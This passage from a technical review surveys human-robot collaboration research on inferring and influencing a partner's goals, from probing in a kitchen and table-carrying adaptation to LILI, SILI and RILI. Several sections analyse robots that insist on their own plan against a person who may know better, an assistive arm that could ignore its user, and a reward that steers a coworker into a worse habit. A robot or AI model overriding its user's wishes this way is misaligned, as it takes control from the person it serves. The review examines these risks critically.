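The score of a state is the total disagreement between goals, taken over every pair:

M(s) = Σ_{i<j} D(π_i(· | s), π_j(· | s)).

D can be any symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a threshold that the designer chooses.

With *total variation* as the measure, two distributions score 0 when they match and 1 when they have no action in common. For example, a cook might be making a salad, a stew or a smoothie. If all three recipes require fetching a tomato next, M is 0. If the salad and stew require an onion next and the smoothie requires yogurt, two of the three pairs differ and M is 2. If the tomato is on the counter and has to go into the bowl for a salad, the pan for a stew or the blender for a smoothie, all three pairs differ and M is 3.

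Unlike entropy reduction, M does not depend on what the robot already believes. The choice between onion and yogurt scores 2 even if the robot has ruled out the smoothie and would learn nothing from the choice. Ghose and colleagues consider this an advantage because a robot that seeks changes in its own belief can spend its time on whatever it is unsure about, including goals that the person does not have.

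To reach such a state, the robot builds a tree of its own possible moves and the person's likely replies, and scores the situation at the end of each branch:

cost = λ₁ × task cost + λ₂ × informativeness cost.

The robot plans with a receding horizon, so it makes only the first move on the branch with the lowest cost. Ghose and colleagues explain that disagreement between goals should make a branch more attractive. But their printed formula adds M itself to a cost that the robot minimizes, which would make such a branch less attractive. The informativeness cost therefore has to be read as falling when M rises.

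### Leaving the distinctive steps to the cook

The cooking task had 30 recipes for oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothies and stew. The person and the robot alternated steps, and the person always went first. Because the person could take so many possible actions, the robot considered only the five most likely at each level of a search tree four moves deep. A neural network trained on 300,000 valid sequences estimated the recipe from the actions so far.

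Here the task term favors *general* actions, which fit many recipes. If the cook's first steps suit both parfait and oatmeal, the robot fetches a spoon, which both need. The cook then has to fetch either the sugar for a parfait or the salt for oatmeal, and that choice reveals the recipe. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mechanism. Nobody can repeat a step, so a robot that uses up the broadly useful ones leaves the person with steps that fit fewer goals.

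The other term compares the belief implied by the person's past actions with the one implied by the imagined future. The 2026 paper describes it both as favoring changes in belief and as keeping the robot on steps relevant to the likely recipe. Tests of each term alone fit the second description better. The robot predicted recipes well but wasted steps when it used only the generality term. Using only the belief term reduced the wasted steps, but the robot predicted recipes poorly. So the person seems to reveal the recipe mostly because the robot does the common steps. The full method did better than either term alone.

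Ghose and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives. The first adapts the 2016 information-gathering method to cooking. The second, Bayesian Delegation, infers the most likely recipe from past actions and helps with that recipe. The third is an earlier version of critical decision points that uses only the kitchen's current state, not the steps that led to it. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average when no steps were wasted.

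| Method | Extra steps in simulation, average | Extra steps with a real robot, smoothie | Extra steps with a real robot, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

In simulation, the full method typically made its first correct guess in the first third of the recipe and its last wrong one around the middle. The information-gain robot tended to commit too early to specific steps, such as fetching an onion when the cook was making a smoothie. This is a weakness in a kitchen, where a probe uses up the robot's turn, but the result is less relevant to driving, where a car can nudge while following its route. The comparison also depends on how well Ghose and colleagues adapted and tuned a method designed for cars.

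The simulated cooks never made mistakes. In the tests with a real robot arm, one of the researchers played the cook and described each action aloud so that the robot could recognize it. The two recipes tested on the arm show that the method runs on a physical robot, but not how it would work with people who know nothing about the method.

Probing barely slows the cooking, because the distinctive steps were part of the recipe anyway and the robot does useful work while it waits for the person's response. Ghose and colleagues gave the belief term ten times the weight of the generality term, but a general action both makes progress and gathers information, so the robot seldom has to give up one for the other. A car that brakes to test the driver behind it does give up progress for information.

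### Flushing out a hider

In the other experiment, the person has an incentive not to reveal anything. A robot seeker chases a second robot, the hider, which follows one of several routes. Each robot can see only what is in front of it. If the hider spots the seeker, it dodges out of view and returns to its route.

The seeker works out the critical decision points in advance, as cells on a map where the hider's possible routes diverge. It scores each imagined future by

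[λ₁ × distance to the hider + λ₂ × hider's distance from the nearest decision point] / b(g),

where b(g) is its belief in the strategy g behind that future. Dividing by the belief makes futures that rest on unlikely strategies expensive. The resulting tactic has two stages. The seeker shows itself so that the hider dodges toward a decision point, then slips out of view so that the hider goes back to its route and gives it away. Being seen throughout would spoil the test, because a dodging hider moves in the same way whatever its route.

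This seeker caught the hider sooner than one that explored at random and one that tried to close the distance, in four simulated environments with 20 episodes per experiment. On real robots, it needed about 27 time steps, while the random explorer needed about 39 more and the direct pursuer about 24 more. A researcher steered the real hider along a prescribed route, so the trials did not test whether an opponent would notice the trick and change plans.

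### When the goal is not on the list

Both tasks require a finite list of goals that includes the person's actual one. Bayes' rule divides belief only among the listed goals, so a robot can become confident in a wrong goal that poorly explains the person's actions. Suppose a cook is making something unlisted, and their first action has a probability of 0.02 under the salad policies and 0.002 under the stew policies. If the robot initially considered salad and stew equally likely, it is now 91 percent sure of salad, even though the action was unlikely under both.

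The method also assumes that the goal stays the same during the task. If a cook switches from stew to salad halfway through, the robot's history of the cook's actions fits neither recipe. *I've Changed My Mind* deals with collaborators who change goals, but the 2026 experiments exclude such collaborators.

The rules of the kitchen matter just as much. Neither the robot nor the cook can wait or repeat a step, so once the robot has taken the common steps, the cook has to make a revealing move. At home, a cook could wipe the counter or wait to see what the robot does next, without revealing what they were making. The workspace layouts of Tung and colleagues do not depend on taking turns in this way.

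## Moving a collaborator from one way of doing a task to another

A robot that has worked out how a person means to do a task can go along with that plan or try to change it. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, study this choice in a task where a person and a robot called HERB carry a table through a door. The pair can turn the table so that HERB faces the door, which gives its forward-facing sensor a clear view, or so that HERB faces away from the door. A person who doesn't know about the sensor may choose the second option. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

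### A partner who might switch

Each way of turning the table is a *mode*, a rule for what both partners do in each situation. The designer can list the modes by hand or extract them from recordings of people doing the task. Some later planners instead learn a partner's hidden strategy from data.

In the *bounded-memory adaptation model*, the person follows one mode and remembers only the last few steps. If the robot has mostly followed a different mode over those steps, the person switches to it with probability α, and otherwise carries on as before. Nikolaidis and colleagues call α the person's *adaptability*. It ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches straight away.

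A short memory keeps the planning problem small, because the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of remembered steps, but the memory can be too short. In a pilot with 30 people, the model used a memory of one step, and in 23 percent of cases the partners kept swapping directions, like two pedestrians who both step aside the same way. When the person went back to their original direction, they matched the robot's previous move, so the robot mistook a stubborn person for an adaptable one. The main experiments used a memory of three steps.

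The planner treats the task as a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP). It observes the table's angle and both partners' recent modes, but has to infer the person's adaptability, α, which can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If all five values are equally likely at first, the expected adaptability is 0.5. A person keeps their own mode after a disagreement with probability 1 − α, so after one refusal to switch, the probabilities of the five values become 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 percent, and the expected adaptability falls to 0.25. It falls to about 0.17 after a second refusal and 0.12 after a third.

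### How long to insist

In a simplified case, each disagreement makes the person switch for good with probability a. The chance that they have switched after n disagreements is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

After three disagreements, this is 0.875 for a = 0.5 and 0.271 for a = 0.1.

Now suppose the robot's mode is worth 5 points more than the person's, and each disagreement costs 1 point. A robot that is willing to insist up to three times will have 1.75 disagreements on average with the more adaptable partner, who often switches early, and 2.71 with the other. Compared with giving way immediately, insisting is worth

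- 0.875 × 5 − 1.75, or about 2.6 points, if a = 0.5
- 0.271 × 5 − 2.71, or about −1.4 points, if a = 0.1.

Each time the robot disagrees, it loses 1 point and has a probability a of gaining 5, so disagreeing is worthwhile on average whenever a is above 0.2. A robot that knew a would therefore either insist until the person switched or never start. Insisting for a while and then giving way makes sense only because the robot is learning about its partner. With the five equally likely values above, the expected adaptability is still above 0.2 after one refusal but below it after two, so the robot insists twice and then gives way. In one of Nikolaidis and colleagues' simulations, a robot with a completely stubborn partner also gave way after two steps.

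Their planner earns a reward only when the table reaches one of the two final positions, and later rewards count for less, so stalling reduces the reward. There is no fixed penalty for each disagreement and, unlike with the probing cars, no bonus for gaining information. The robot tests its partner's willingness to switch because the result affects which position it should aim for.

### The table-carrying experiments

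The first experiment took place online, with 69 usable participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants clicked a button to choose which way to turn the table. If HERB chose the same direction, they saw a video of the table turning. Otherwise, they saw a message that they and the robot had disagreed. The researchers started the table at a slight angle so that the position with HERB facing away looked closer, and they excluded anyone who still preferred the robot's position.

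Each participant worked with one of three robots. The *fixed* robot always turned the table its own way, so people had to switch to that way to finish. The *mutual-adaptation* robot used the planner. The *cross-training* robot swapped roles with the person partway through and learned the person's preference from their actions.

| Robot | Participants who ended with the robot's mode | Trust |
|---|---|---|
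| Fixed | All, since the task could not end otherwise | Lower than for mutual adaptation (p = 0.048) |
| Mutual adaptation | 57% | Higher than for fixed, and no worse than for cross-training |
| Cross-training | 26% | About as high as for mutual adaptation |

The difference between 57 percent (13 of 23 people) and 26 percent (6 of 23) is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the groups were small. To measure trust, participants rated the statement "HERB is trustworthy" from one to five. Participants who worked with the mutual-adaptation robot were not significantly more satisfied than those who worked with the fixed one, perhaps because they spent so little time with it.

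"Task performance" here means reaching the position that the researchers assumed was better. They did not show that the table got through the door faster or more safely, and nobody physically carried a table with HERB. The experiment supports the claim that a robot can get some people to switch without losing much of their trust, but it can't show how much switching helped.

### People learn that the robot gives way

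The researchers expected stubborn participants to trust the robot more after it gave way to them, and so become more willing to follow it. To test this, they had 43 people do the table task in two parts and reset the robot's belief between parts. Trust rose among participants who had not switched to the robot's mode in the first part, but only 13 percent of them switched in the second. Everyone who had switched in the first part stayed with the robot's mode. Overall, 47 percent followed the robot in the first part and 53 percent in the second, a difference that was not significant.

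Another 58 people did the table task and then crossed a hallway toward the robot, where each had to choose a side. In the hallway, 79 percent of those who had held out with the table held out again, while only half of those who had switched did so again. Some of the holdouts had noticed how the robot worked, and one explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

This is a problem for a planner that treats adaptability as a fixed trait. A person's willingness to switch also depends on what they expect the robot to do, and each time the robot gives way, the person has a reason to hold out next time. The table task predicted behavior in the hallway but explained only about 12 percent of the variation.

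### When only the robot can move things

A stubborn partner can stop the table from moving, so even a robot planning only to finish the task must eventually give way. An assistive robot arm that a person steers with a joystick doesn't have to, because the arm does all the moving. If its planner maximized task reward alone, the arm would go to whichever bottle the planner scored highest and ignore the joystick.

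*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds a penalty for each step on which the robot seems to be following a different goal from the user's. With a stubborn user, the penalties add up to more than the better bottle is worth, so the arm goes where the user wants. An adaptable user soon stops disagreeing, which keeps the total penalty small enough for the robot to pursue the better bottle. The penalty depends on how likely the user is to think the robot is pursuing a different goal, so it is smaller for an ambiguous movement than for an openly contrary one. The robot can start by moving the arm straight ahead, which fits both bottles, and check whether the user keeps pushing the joystick to one side.

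In an experiment with 51 people, this robot performed significantly better than one that always followed the user, and users still trusted it. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) also compares it with a robot that always went to its own preferred bottle. That robot performed best "by definition," since the researchers had decided which bottle was best, but users trusted it less. The designer chooses the size of the penalty, which determines how much the user's wishes count.

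### Failing on purpose

In the bounded-memory model, people copy the robot without learning why its way is better. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) instead models a person who gradually learns what the robot can and can't do.

The person and the robot clear a table three times. The person puts cups in a blue bin, and the robot picks up bottles. The robot doesn't have the location of a second, green bin, and may push the green bin into the blue one and knock the blue one off the table. It also can't lift the farther bottle while there is water in it. At first, the person doesn't know about either problem. The team's reward in each round is the number of objects that end up in the bins.

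| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The person starts by clearing only the cups. Each time the robot acts, the person has a 90 percent chance in the model of learning the best reply to that action, but learns nothing about the best replies to other actions. If the robot tries for both bottles every time, its expected score is 0 points in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, for a total of 7.56. If it picks up the closest bottle every time, the expected total is 6.78. The planner therefore has the robot try for both bottles in the first round, even though it will fail, so that the person will probably empty the bottle in the next.

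A planner that assumes people learn the whole table at once instead picks up the closest bottle first, which earns a point, and then tries for both. It calculates an expected total of 8.56 points, but if the person has learned only about the bins, the second round fails and the expected total is 4.6.

The researchers compared these two planners with 60 participants on a university campus. The planner that allowed for partial learning earned 42 percent more than the other when it had to infer what people had learned, and 52 percent more when an experimenter asked participants what they would do next and told the robot. When the other planner had to infer what people had learned, six out of ten people left the water in the bottle in the second round. The 90 percent learning rate was too high for the second round, when 73 percent of those who had seen the deliberate failure emptied the bottle.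 By the third round, everyone had learned to do so.

People learned all this partly from an experimenter, who told them that the robot's motors had exceeded their torque limits and briefly explained torque. The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative, telling people that the full bottle is too heavy. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) adds robot speech to the bounded-memory model, giving the robot another way to influence its partner.

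### Handing over an object so that the easy grip is a good one

A robot can also change a person's options without changing how the person chooses among them. In the handover task, which Dragan studied with Aaron Bestick and Ruzena Bajcsy, the planner calculates the person's most comfortable grip at the handover for each way the robot could hold the object. It then adds the discomfort of putting the object down with that grip.

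Suppose someone can take a mug from below or by the side. Taking it from below has a discomfort of 1 now and 6 at the shelf, while taking it by the side has a discomfort of 2 now and 1 at the shelf. They take it from below, for a total of 7. If the robot holds the mug so that its hand blocks the grip from below, the person takes it by the side and the total is 3. The person is slightly less comfortable at first but doesn't have to twist an arm later. In simulation and in a user study, the robot led people to better grips.

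The result depends on having the right measure of discomfort. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that they had "simply written down" a measure that seemed reasonable in the earlier work. That measure might have been wrong even for the average person, and people with an injury or disability may differ a lot from the average. They therefore have the robot learn a measure for each person from the grips that person chooses. It is based on how far each joint is from a comfortable neutral position, with some joints counting more than others.

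This is the same trade-off as with the probing cars. In simulations with a simple two-joint arm, a robot that chose the most informative handovers learned fastest but made the simulated person less comfortable while learning. A robot that always chose the handover it predicted would be most comfortable could fail to learn how much each joint mattered. In a study with people, the robot could also learn during handovers, but the advantage of informative ones depended on which objects it had.

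### Changing whom a team follows

A robot working with several people may be able to redirect the group by influencing one of them. *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams* (Li, Kwon and Sadigh) represents a team as a graph that links each member to the teammate or goal they are probably following. The roles of leader and follower emerge during the task, unlike the fixed order of moves in a Stackelberg game. A neural network, trained on 186 games between pairs of people and on simulated games, estimates the probability of each link from how people move.

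The robot uses the graph to predict how its next few movements will change the links, and chooses the movements that make a teammate most likely to follow it. In ten simulated runs, the estimated probability that a teammate was following the robot averaged 73 percent, compared with 26 percent for a robot that moved at random. But this estimate came from the same graph the robot was trying to change, so it is weak evidence that the teammate was following.

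In a more useful test, three simulated people and a robot chose among several goals. Only the robot knew which goal was best, and at least two of the people had to reach it together.

| Robot's tactic | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence the closest person | 59 | 38 | 29 | 27 | 22 |
| Influence the person with the most influence | 57 | 36 | 32 | 24 | 19 |
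| Go straight to the best goal | 60 | 42 | 28 | 24 | 21 |
| Move at random | 55 | 35 | 24 | 21 | 20 |

The numbers are successes out of 100 games. Going straight to the goal worked better with two or three goals, and the better graph-based tactic was slightly ahead with four or more. The gap was never more than four games, too small to show a real advantage. The simulated people were easy to lead in one respect, because they always moved partly toward the center of the group. The robot could move five times as far as they could in each step.

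The graph was more useful for hindering a team. When the robot tried to keep simulated people from agreeing on a goal, the better graph-based tactic delayed them longer than any simpler tactic in every setting the researchers tried. With two goals and five people, the game lasted 551 steps on average, compared with 472 for the best simpler tactic.

Li and colleagues also had the robot play a chasing game with real people, in which it had to identify and catch the top predator. In six games with three people, it was in contact with its target for 231 steps on average, compared with 137 for a robot that stayed near the middle of the group. This suggests that the method can identify who is chasing whom, but the game did not involve persuading people to choose a better goal. With five people, some formed alliances, which a model built from pairs could not represent. In a preliminary demonstration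 with small wheeled robots on a tabletop, people steered some of the robots while another used the method to try to lead them to the better of two goals. The researchers did not report how often this worked.

### When the robot is wrong about the better way

In all of these studies, the researchers decided which way was better or wrote the measure used to judge it. For the table, they assumed HERB should face the door. In the hallway, they asked each person which side they preferred and then gave the robot the same preference to guarantee a conflict, so "better" there meant better for the robot. The assistive arm and the table-clearing robot are both given the correct goal or payoffs at the start. This is reasonable when the robot has information the person lacks, such as what its sensor can see or how much it can lift, but less reasonable when the person knows something the robot doesn't.

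Suppose someone keeps turning the table away from the robot's preferred position because they can see a child behind the door. With the bounded-memory model, the robot interprets each refusal as evidence that the person is stubborn, never as evidence that it has chosen the wrong position. This is because the model treats the person's adaptability, α, as uncertain but the value of each position as known. The robot eventually gives way to a stubborn partner, which gives them some protection, but an adaptable partner goes along with the robot's mistake.

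In the earlier numerical case, the robot insists at most twice, so a partner with a = 0.5 has a 75 percent chance of switching to its mode. If that mode is actually 5 points worse than the person's, the team loses 5.25 points on average with this partner, but only 2 points, all from disagreements, with a partner who never switches. When the robot is right, the team with the adaptable partner gains 2.25 points on average. Insisting therefore raises that team's expected score only if the robot is right more than 70 percent of the time.

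Dragan argues that robots should be uncertain about their own objectives and treat people's behavior as evidence about those objectives. A refusal would therefore lower the robot's confidence in its preferred mode. If people refuse half the time when the robot is right and 90 percent of the time when it is wrong, three refusals in a row reduce its confidence from 90 percent to 61 percent. The robot would then have a reason to give way even to someone who usually adapts.

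*LeadVLA* (2026) uses simulated followers to train a robot to lead someone along a route. If a follower doesn't set off, the robot should typically stop and wait. Waiting leaves the person free not to follow, but the robot still has to find out whether they are distracted, unable to keep up, or unwilling to go that way.

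## Rewarding the robot for keeping a partner's strategy steady

The table-carrying planner starts with a list of modes and a rule for how people switch between them. A robot that meets the same partner many times can instead learn the modes and the rule from experience. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an automated car and a driver who meet every day on their commutes. If the car slows down for no apparent reason, the driver may slow down too the first time but go around it the next day. The car can record how each encounter went and learn how its behavior affects the next encounter.

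### Learning a strategy from its effects

Xie and colleagues call their method LILI, for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. It assumes that the partner keeps to one *latent strategy* throughout an encounter, such as following the car or passing it. The robot represents this strategy as a short list of numbers, z. The strategy can change between encounters, and the *latent dynamics* are the rule for that change: the next strategy depends on the current one and on what happened in the encounter. LILI trains three neural networks:

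- The *encoder* receives the states, actions and rewards that the robot recorded in the last encounter, and outputs a prediction of z for the next one.
- The *decoder* receives this z, along with the robot's state and action at one moment in the new encounter, and predicts the robot's next state and reward.
- The *policy* receives the robot's current state and z, and chooses an action.

The robot has no labels for the partner's true strategy, so it learns z from the decoder's prediction errors. Suppose a partner always merges into the lane the robot used last time. The decoder can predict a collision in the left lane only if z indicates that the partner will be there, so training the two networks together teaches the encoder to include that information. The encoder can leave out habits that never affect the robot's observations or rewards.

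The policy learns to maximize total reward over many encounters, with later ones counting for less. As with the merging car, influence is a by-product of this reward. In a simulated chase, the robot tries to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moves one step clockwise if the robot finishes inside the circle and one step counterclockwise if it finishes outside. A simplified version of LILI that maximizes reward only for the current encounter goes straight to the target, however far away it is. The full version stops short or overshoots so that the target moves back and forth near the robot's starting point.

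In this chase, LILI's average reward was −0.72, close to the −0.54 averaged by a robot that could see the target. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method that does not model the partner, averaged about −5. LILI's advantage shrank when the target had a longer memory. When the target's direction depended on where the robot had finished in most of the last 11 encounters, LILI averaged −4.49, not much better than SAC.

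Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker aimed left, middle or right, always away from where the blocker had last blocked, so it never aimed at the same place twice in a row. The blocker earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left. LILI blocked 91 percent of the last 100 shots in training, compared with 44 percent for SAC. It also got the striker to aim left 41 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent maximum possible under the striker's rule. With the simplified version, the striker aimed at all three places equally often.

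The full version didn't work well against people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which often failed when a person's shot was slightly off. Xie and colleagues therefore tested the simplified version against one expert human, who also aimed away from the last block. It stopped 29 of 40 shots, and SAC stopped 18. This suggests that the method can predict a person who plays by roughly the rule it trained on, but the test didn't show whether it can influence people.

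### Adding a reward for steadiness

LILI has to estimate the partner's strategy, learn how it changes, and find a good response to each strategy. Wang and colleagues argue that this can take an impractical amount of data, and that the robot should instead get the partner to settle on one strategy. In their volleyball example, a player steps back from the ball so that the teammate learns to go for it every time.

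Their method, Stable Influencing of Latent Intent (SILI), uses LILI's encoder and decoder. Two successive strategies are *pairwise ε-stable* if

d(z_{j+1}, z_j) < ε,

where d is a distance between strategies, ε is a threshold, and j numbers the encounters. The robot's stability reward is the negative of the distance between the last two predicted strategies:

stability reward = −d(z_j, z_{j−1}).

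The policy therefore receives both of these predictions. Its total reward is

total reward = (1 − b) × task reward + b × stability reward,

where b is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the belief b in the probing methods. Wang and colleagues used b = 0.5 in their main experiments.

If strategies vary continuously, d is the straight-line distance between them. If the encoder sorts them into categories instead, the stability reward is 0 when the category stays the same and −1 when it changes. Wang and colleagues found that categories gave a more consistent reward, since it is easier to tell whether two strategies belong in the same category than to measure how far apart they are.

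Because the definition compares only consecutive encounters, it allows slow drift. If z moves by 0.09 each time and ε is 0.1, every pair of consecutive strategies counts as stable, but after 50 encounters the partner may be 4.5 units from where they started. Wang and colleagues suggest that future work measure the average change over a longer window.

### Seven partners with a built-in way to hold them steady

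Wang and colleagues tested SILI in seven simulated tasks, four of which are versions of the circle chase. Every partner was an agent programmed to keep its strategy the same if the robot acted in a certain way.

| Task | What the robot tries to do | What keeps the partner steady | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle: three goals, eight goals, continuous positions, or unequal goals | Reach a hidden partner | Finishing outside the circle | The partner moves to another position |
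| Driving | Pass a slower car before a hazard in the center lane | Moving into the left lane early, so that the other car goes right next time | The other car cuts into the lane where the robot last passed |
| Robot arm | Reach the partner's chosen goal, one of three | Finishing with the hand above a set height | The partner changes goals |
| Speaker and listener | Reach a goal that the speaker names in code | Going near the speaker | The speaker may change the code |

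The researchers compared SILI with LILI, SAC and a robot that received only the stability reward. They also compared it with SMiRL, which rewards a robot for reaching familiar states, and Oracle, which observed the partner's true strategy. Across the tasks, SILI earned about as much task reward as Oracle and clearly more than the others. In the driving task, SILI was the only method that learned to avoid all collisions.

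In the speaker-listener task, SILI even beat Oracle. Oracle was given the speaker's current code but still had to learn what each message meant in each code, and the code could change partway through an encounter. SILI, which in this task could observe whether the code had changed, learned by about the 250th encounter to take a detour past the speaker that kept the code fixed, so it had only one set of meanings to learn. LILI briefly took the same detour around the 1,250th encounter but stopped after its task reward fell.

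These results show that a stability reward can help a robot find and use a way to hold its partner steady, but not that such a way exists for people, or that a robot could find it in a reasonable number of encounters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stabilizing a partner is not always possible. LILI's air hockey striker is an example, because its rule makes it change its aim every time.

### When the steady partner is the worse one

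Suppose a robot delivers parts to a coworker who alternates between two nearby benches. A robot that predicts the coworker perfectly earns 10 points per round. It could also get the coworker to stay at a bench farther away, where each delivery earns 6. If the stability reward is −1 for a switch and 0 otherwise, the total rewards per round are

alternating coworker: 10(1 − b) − b = 10 − 11b

steady coworker: 6(1 − b) = 6 − 6b.

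The steady coworker gives the higher total when 5b is greater than 4, or b is greater than 0.8. At b = 0.5, alternating totals 4.5 and staying steady totals 3, so the robot lets the coworker alternate. At b = 0.9, alternating totals 0.1 and staying steady totals 0.6, so the robot keeps the coworker at the far bench and loses 4 points of task reward every round. The coworker becomes no easier to predict, because the robot could already predict the alternation perfectly.

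In general, the robot will give up as much as b/(1 − b) points of task reward to avoid a switch with a penalty of 1, which is 1 point at b = 0.5 and 9 points at b = 0.9. The value of b needed to prevent a switch therefore depends on the scale of the task reward. If the same deliveries earned 100 and 60 points, b would have to exceed about 0.976 before the robot kept the coworker at the far bench.

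The stability reward is more useful while the robot is still learning. Suppose it can't yet predict which nearby bench the coworker will use, so guessing earns 4 points on average, while its early attempts at delivering to the far bench earn 3.5. With task reward alone, the robot guesses and may never learn to earn 6 at the far bench. With b = 0.5, guessing while the coworker switches every round gives a total of 1.5, and delivering to a steady coworker at the far bench gives 1.75, so the robot stays with the far bench and improves. LILI seems to have lacked this incentive when it gave up the detour past the speaker.

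According to Wang and colleagues, stabilizing should do no harm in the long run if the robot can hold the partner in a strategy that is worth at least as much to the robot as any other, assuming the robot responds as well as possible. The coworker example fails this condition because the only steady strategy is worth 6 and the others are worth 10. In most of the simulated tasks, all the partner's strategies were equally good for the robot, so keeping the partner steady could rarely leave the robot with a worse one.

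The condition also seems to leave out the reward the robot gives up to keep the partner steady. If the robot could keep the coworker at a nearby bench only by making a detour that lowers its reward by 3 points per round, the highest possible reward for that bench would still be 10, but the robot would earn 7.

The circle task with unequal goals is closer to the coworker example. The partner would not stay at either of the two goals near the robot's starting point, but it would stay at a third, farther away. SILI held the partner at the far goal and earned more reward than the baselines that chased it between the near ones. Those baselines predicted the partner poorly, so the result doesn't show that keeping a partner steady would be better than predicting it well.

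Wang and colleagues also varied b in the circle task with three goals. The robot learned to hold its partner steady when b was at least 0.4, and earned the most task reward when b was between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8, it neglected the task. The researchers suggest starting with a high b and reducing it over time, so that the robot first steadies its partner and then learns to respond well. In the coworker example, lowering b below 0.8 would remove the incentive to stay at the far bench. But a robot that had only worked with a steady coworker would have had little practice at predicting an alternating one, and might still stay there.

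A partner who reliably alternates between strategies is as predictable as one who never changes, but SILI penalizes the alternation. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use an objective that avoids this penalty. In their theory, agents that keep learning from one another eventually settle into a repeating cycle of behavior, and a fixed strategy is a cycle of length one. Each agent tries to maximize its average reward over the cycle, so it prefers an alternation that averages 10 per round to a fixed strategy that averages 6.

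Kim and colleagues also criticize methods, such as LILI and SILI, that discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an agent effectively looks about 100 steps ahead. It may therefore choose actions that bring high rewards while its partner is still learning but lead the partner into worse habits later.

### Partners who follow different rules

LILI and SILI both assume that every partner changes strategy by the same rule. But if one coworker moves away from the robot and another follows it, the same encounter should lead to different predictions. *RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent; Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) addresses this by giving the encoder the last several encounters instead of just one. A sequence of positions can show whether a partner tends to move clockwise or counterclockwise, which the last position alone can't. RILI trains with several simulated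 partners, without any signal marking when one replaces another. It has no stability reward, so any influence comes from pursuing the task.

With a new partner, a version called RILI-Transfer keeps its old policy and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then samples movements it used with earlier partners, predicts the reward each would earn with this person, and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. A robot that already knows how to push blocks across a table can therefore concentrate on learning how the new person will respond.

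Parekh and colleagues compared RILI-Transfer with SILI in a study with 18 people. In each of 35 rounds, a robot arm pushed four colored blocks to different distances from the participant, who then built a tower. The robot's goal was to get the blocks in a particular order, which it never told the participant. Six people had instructions to build from the top down, starting with the closest block, six from the middle out, and six from the ends in. Both methods had been trained on simulated versions of the first two rules but not the last.

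RILI-Transfer earned higher rewards than SILI with all three groups, and SILI's rewards fluctuated. SILI often left the blocks at similar distances, so people had no clear order to follow and built random towers. The difference in rewards over the last five rounds was significant (F(1, 88) = 72.06, p < .001), but the test appears to treat 90 rounds from 18 people as independent observations.

SILI's poor result more likely came from its assumption that everyone follows the same rule than from its goal of steadiness, since the target tower was the same every time, though the two methods also differed in how they adapted to new people. The study shows that RILI-Transfer can infer how someone is building and arrange the blocks accordingly, but the researchers had told people how to build, which limits the result.

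### Learning the rule separately from the strategy

In Parekh and Losey's *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), one network in RILI's encoder infers the partner's strategy in each encounter, and another uses the last four strategies to infer the rule by which the partner changes strategy. A third combines the rule, the latest strategy and the latest encounter to predict the next strategy and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The policy receives both the prediction and its uncertainty, so the robot can choose an action that works reasonably well against several strategies when the prediction is uncertain.

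In simulations where the partner's rule had a 1 percent chance of changing after each encounter, RILI did about as well as a robot that could see the partner's strategy, while LILI and SILI did little better than SAC. RILI's advantage narrowed when the rule changed more often. At 20 percent, it did much worse than it had at 1 percent, because four past encounters are of little use for predicting the partner's behavior if the rule has just changed.

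Parekh and Losey also derive a limit on how badly a trained robot is likely to do with new partners. Suppose costs range from 0 to 1, and the robot has trained with N rules drawn at random from a population. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average cost over that population is at most

measured cost + √[(K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N],

where K measures how far the robot's learned distribution over strategies and rules is from the one it started with. With 40 rules and δ = 0.05, the added margin is at least 0.26, even if K is zero. It takes about 1,000 rules to bring that minimum down to 0.06. The guarantee also requires new partners to come from the same population as the training partners, and a set of programmed rules is not a random sample of how people behave.

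The researchers then tested the method in a virtual game of tag with 22 people. Participants hid somewhere on a circle, and the robot tried to reach them without seeing where they were. With each method, the robot started with no experience and kept learning from one participant to the next for 15,000 rounds. RILI caught people 37 percent more often than LILI. In the last 1,000 rounds, people also hid significantly more often in the half of the circle nearest RILI's starting point, where they were easier to catch. This is some evidence that RILI influenced people who were free to choose their own tactics, although the researchers limited each move to a quarter of the circle because early participants always went to the point opposite the robot.

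In another experiment, 11 people each chose one of five colored blocks per round, and a robot tried to choose the same color without seeing their choice. The robot had first practiced for 10,000 rounds with simulated people. Over 30 rounds, RILI matched 10 of the 11 participants more often than LILI did. LILI reached for the middle block 86.7 percent of the time, which kept it fairly close to whatever the person chose. Two participants who copied the robot's last choice ended up choosing the middle block too. LILI's repetitive behavior made these two steadier even without a stability reward, but RILI still matched them more often.

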